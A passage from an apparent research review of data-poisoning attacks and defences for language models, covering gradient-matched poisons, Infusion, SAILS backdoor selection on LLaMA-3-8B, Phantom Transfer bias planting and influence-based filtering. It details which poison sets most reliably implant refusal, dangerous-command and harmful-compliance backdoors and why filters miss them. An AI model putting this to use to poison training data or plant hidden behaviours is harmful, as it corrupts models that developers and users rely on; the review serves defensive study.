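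The poisons transferred between model sizes, and those made on the largest model worked best on the smallest. But they were gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected every one, although Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much ordinary text it would also reject. The sample poison they print repeats several words from the end of the secret sequence, so the optimisation seems to have partly rebuilt the text it was supposed to leave out. The gradient objective therefore works for language models, but so far it hasn't produced poisons as inconspicuous as those in images.

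### Editing examples that already exist

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, start from real training examples and use influence estimates to decide which to edit and how. Suppose the attacker changes example i slightly, so that its gradient changes by Δgᵢ. With N training examples and H the parameter Hessian of the training loss, the predicted rise in the log-probability of the adversarial label is

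(1/N) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ Δgᵢ.

If H were the identity matrix, this would be the increase in the dot product between the poison's gradient and g_t, divided by N. Infusion is therefore closely related to gradient matching. The factor H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, where a small push moves the parameters further.

On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of 45,000 images and retrained a small ResNet for one epoch from a late checkpoint. The probability of the adversarial label rose in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23 percentage points. They report that the model gave this label in 37% of trials, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten classes for each of 200 images, including the class the model already predicted. Excluding those 200 trials, the attack changed the model's answer in 547 of 1,800 trials, or 30%. The attack transferred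 weakly between two types of network.

The results on text were much weaker. One experiment used a small model trained to encrypt text by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The attacker directly changed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Nobody could do this by publishing text. Even so, the model still assigned high probability to the right answer, and the attack mostly strengthened alternatives that were already fairly plausible under the model.

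The more realistic experiment used a model with 8 million parameters trained on 2.12 million children's stories. Rosser and colleagues wanted it to predict one animal's name in place of another's. They replaced about 19 tokens, roughly a tenth of the text, in each of 100 stories, and retrained the model for the last 1,000 steps. The chosen animal's probability rose more than other animals' did, but it exceeded the correct animal's at only 0.1% of positions.

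Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only on images, and that its effects on language models fade with longer training. The first claim matches the results, but the second goes a little beyond them. Rosser and colleagues measured the fading on CIFAR-10, where retraining from earlier checkpoints weakened the attack, but they used a single retraining length in each language experiment. Fading on text is likely, but it is an extrapolation from images.

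### Which poisons, not just how many

An attacker can also choose which poisons to insert without changing their wording. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors introduced during fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model. They fixed the trigger, the behaviour, the clean data and the number of poisons, and varied only which examples from a pool of 800 or 900 carried the trigger. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

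The search method, SAILS, fine-tunes the model on several hundred random sets of poisons and trains a small text model to predict how well a set will work. It then ranks very many untried sets and tests only the most promising. The table gives success rates for three behaviours: refusing harmless requests, printing a dangerous command and agreeing to harmful requests. Each set had two to five poisons among 100 or 200 clean examples.

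| How the attacker chose the set | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Highest gradient cosines | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| Best influence estimate | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Scoring poisons one at a time works poorly because their effects don't simply add up. In the refusal test, the best sets Muhamed and colleagues could build one example at a time succeeded 0% of the time with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best poison did not work. In a smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates let the attacker find poisons with higher influence scores, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

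This fits the finding on images that a few effective poisons can make an attack succeed, and it adds that a poison's value depends on which others it is combined with. A defender has an easier task than this attacker, since separating poisons from clean text doesn't require ranking the poisons among themselves. But a low influence estimate for one example is little guide to its effect in combination with others.

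The results show that a defence tested only on random poisons has been tested against a weak attacker. They don't show that well-chosen sets are hard to detect. Every poison pairs a fixed trigger with the attacker's behaviour, and Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their sets against spectral signatures or any other active defence. The attack's success also depended heavily on the training run. When they doubled the clean data, the attack failed completely with full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data, but it still reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches.

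### Data that an informed defender could not clean

Most of the defences examined earlier exploit some trace of how the attacker makes the poisons. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack where knowing the procedure is not enough to defend against it. A language model with a hidden instruction to favour some person, country or religion wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed answers that referred to the favoured subject. Other models, including some from a different developer, still came to name that subject as their favourite after being fine-tuned on the remaining answers.

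They report that the attack survived 11 data-level defences, though one of these appears to be a comparison that removes a random tenth of the data. In the strictest tests, a language model that knew the attack method and the favoured subject flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, although similarly informed judges had caught every example in several other attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the favoured subject after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

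| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Fully informed language model as judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

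Paraphrasing roughly halved the average rate in this model, from 60% to 33%, though Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

Unlike gradient matching, Phantom Transfer does not optimise the text against a gradient or target a single test input. But in both attacks, the examples look harmless one by one and work through their combined effect, which makes them difficult for any defence that keeps or discards examples individually. The mechanism behind Phantom Transfer is still unknown. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between subtle habits of wording and particular subjects during pre-training.

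The conditions were also unusually hard for filters. In the main tests every training example was poisoned, so outlier detectors had no clean majority to compare against, and removing half the examples would have left the rest just as poisoned. The strength of the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number, so 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples did as much as 4,000 among 10,000. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) mixed clean answers into the poisoned data in the same setting and found no transfer at the smaller poisoned shares. The image attacks poisoned 1% or less of the training data, which would therefore probably be too little for this attack. The paper also found that transfer was weakest when training updated all of the model's parameters.

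The tests also did not cover the defences most relevant here. None of the 11 defences used the trained model's gradients or estimated influence. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to use features from the model trained on the suspect data, but the tests used features from a separate text-embedding network.

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), a reply, suggests that the data do contain a detectable trace. It found that simple text embeddings can match a poisoned dataset to its hidden bias, and can even discover the topic from scratch. Filtering can still fail, because a shift too small to identify individual poisoned answers can be detectable across a whole dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poison shifts some measurement of the text by a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold halfway between the poisoned and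 clean averages would classify a single answer correctly only 52% of the time. But the average of 10,000 independent answers has a standard error of a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the same shift would be ten standard errors. A defender could then reject the dataset without being able to tell which answers are poisoned.

### Influence as a filter for text

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) is the fullest test of influence-based filtering on language models. It fine-tunes nine models to summarise documents, with up to 20% of the examples poisoned in the main tests. The poisons are rewritten summaries that reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a social bias. The defender estimates how much each example influences the average loss over 1,000 clean documents, then checks the most influential fifth for these four kinds of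 damage. To make the model unlearn the flagged examples, the defender trains it further to raise its loss on them.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poisons, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the checks then found 84% to 94% of the poisons. If this means 84% to 94% of the poisons in the top fifth, the defence found about 60% to 80% of all the poisons. The reported figures can't be shares of all the poisons, because the checks cover only the top fifth.

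They also tested an attacker who spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, and the reported share fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. If the three levels are equal thirds of the ranking, the top fifth held at most about a third of the poisons, and the defence would have found at most a quarter. They still report that unlearning removed the bad behaviour almost as well as before, which their account doesn't explain.

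These poisons are much cruder than gradient-matching ones. A summary that contradicts its document produces a large error, so it has a large gradient and a strong influence on ordinary summaries. The average loss is also a poor guide to an attack on one chosen prompt, as it is for single-target attacks on images. The content checks require the defender to guess what kind of damage the attacker wants.

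Thota and Nilizadeh test for poisoning when the defender has only the finished model. They make small edits to a document's opening sentences and measure how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its output. Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones 8.2 to 10.9. Like the curvature tests for image backdoors, this test measures sensitivity to input, but it doesn't identify any poisons.

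Other work gives reasons to be careful with influence scores on text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three estimators by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property in question. *Delta-Influence*, which introduces a method for tracing poisons, states in its abstract that two leading estimators often fail to connect a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisons behind it.

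Removing training examples may not work even when they are ranked correctly. Luo and colleagues looked for the examples that most affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, while rewriting the answers in them had large effects. Many examples teach this natural behaviour, so losing a few has little effect. Clean data may not teach a planted behaviour, which would make deletion more effective, but their experiments don't test that.

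An attacker who poisons a language model's training text wants to produce a general behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the influence of training examples on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, rather than on particular test examples. Simple versions of the method matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster. The method could help a defender who suspects a kind of behaviour but has no example of the prompt that triggers it.

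### What still rests on images

There seem to be no published tests of the gradient-space and noise-based defences against gradient-matched poisons in text. The closest results concern other attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd, for example, started from a known target and traced the attack back to poisoned film reviews.

Some of the algebra does carry over. A language model's last layer is also linear with a softmax, so for a single token the gradient again factors into an error vector r and a feature vector h. A document's gradient is the sum over its tokens, and the last-layer dot product of two documents is

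Σₛ Σₜ (rₛ · r′ₜ)(hₛ · h′ₜ),

with s running over the tokens of one document and t over those of the other. Many weak matches can therefore add up within a single document, as well as across the poisons.

EPIC might behave differently on language models. It looks for isolated gradients in a space that has at most nine dimensions on CIFAR-10, but hundreds or thousands in a language model. Ordinary documents may all look isolated there. But Bouaziz and colleagues inserted each of their poisons more than once, and identical copies have identical gradients, so every copy would have a close neighbour unless the defender had removed duplicates first.

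The nearest substitute for pixel noise in text is paraphrasing. It would presumably destroy gradient-matched gibberish, whose effect depends on exact tokens. But it only weakened Phantom Transfer, which seems to depend on something that survives rewording. Limiting the length of each gradient looks even less promising against Phantom Transfer, because the main tests had no clean examples to outweigh the poisons.
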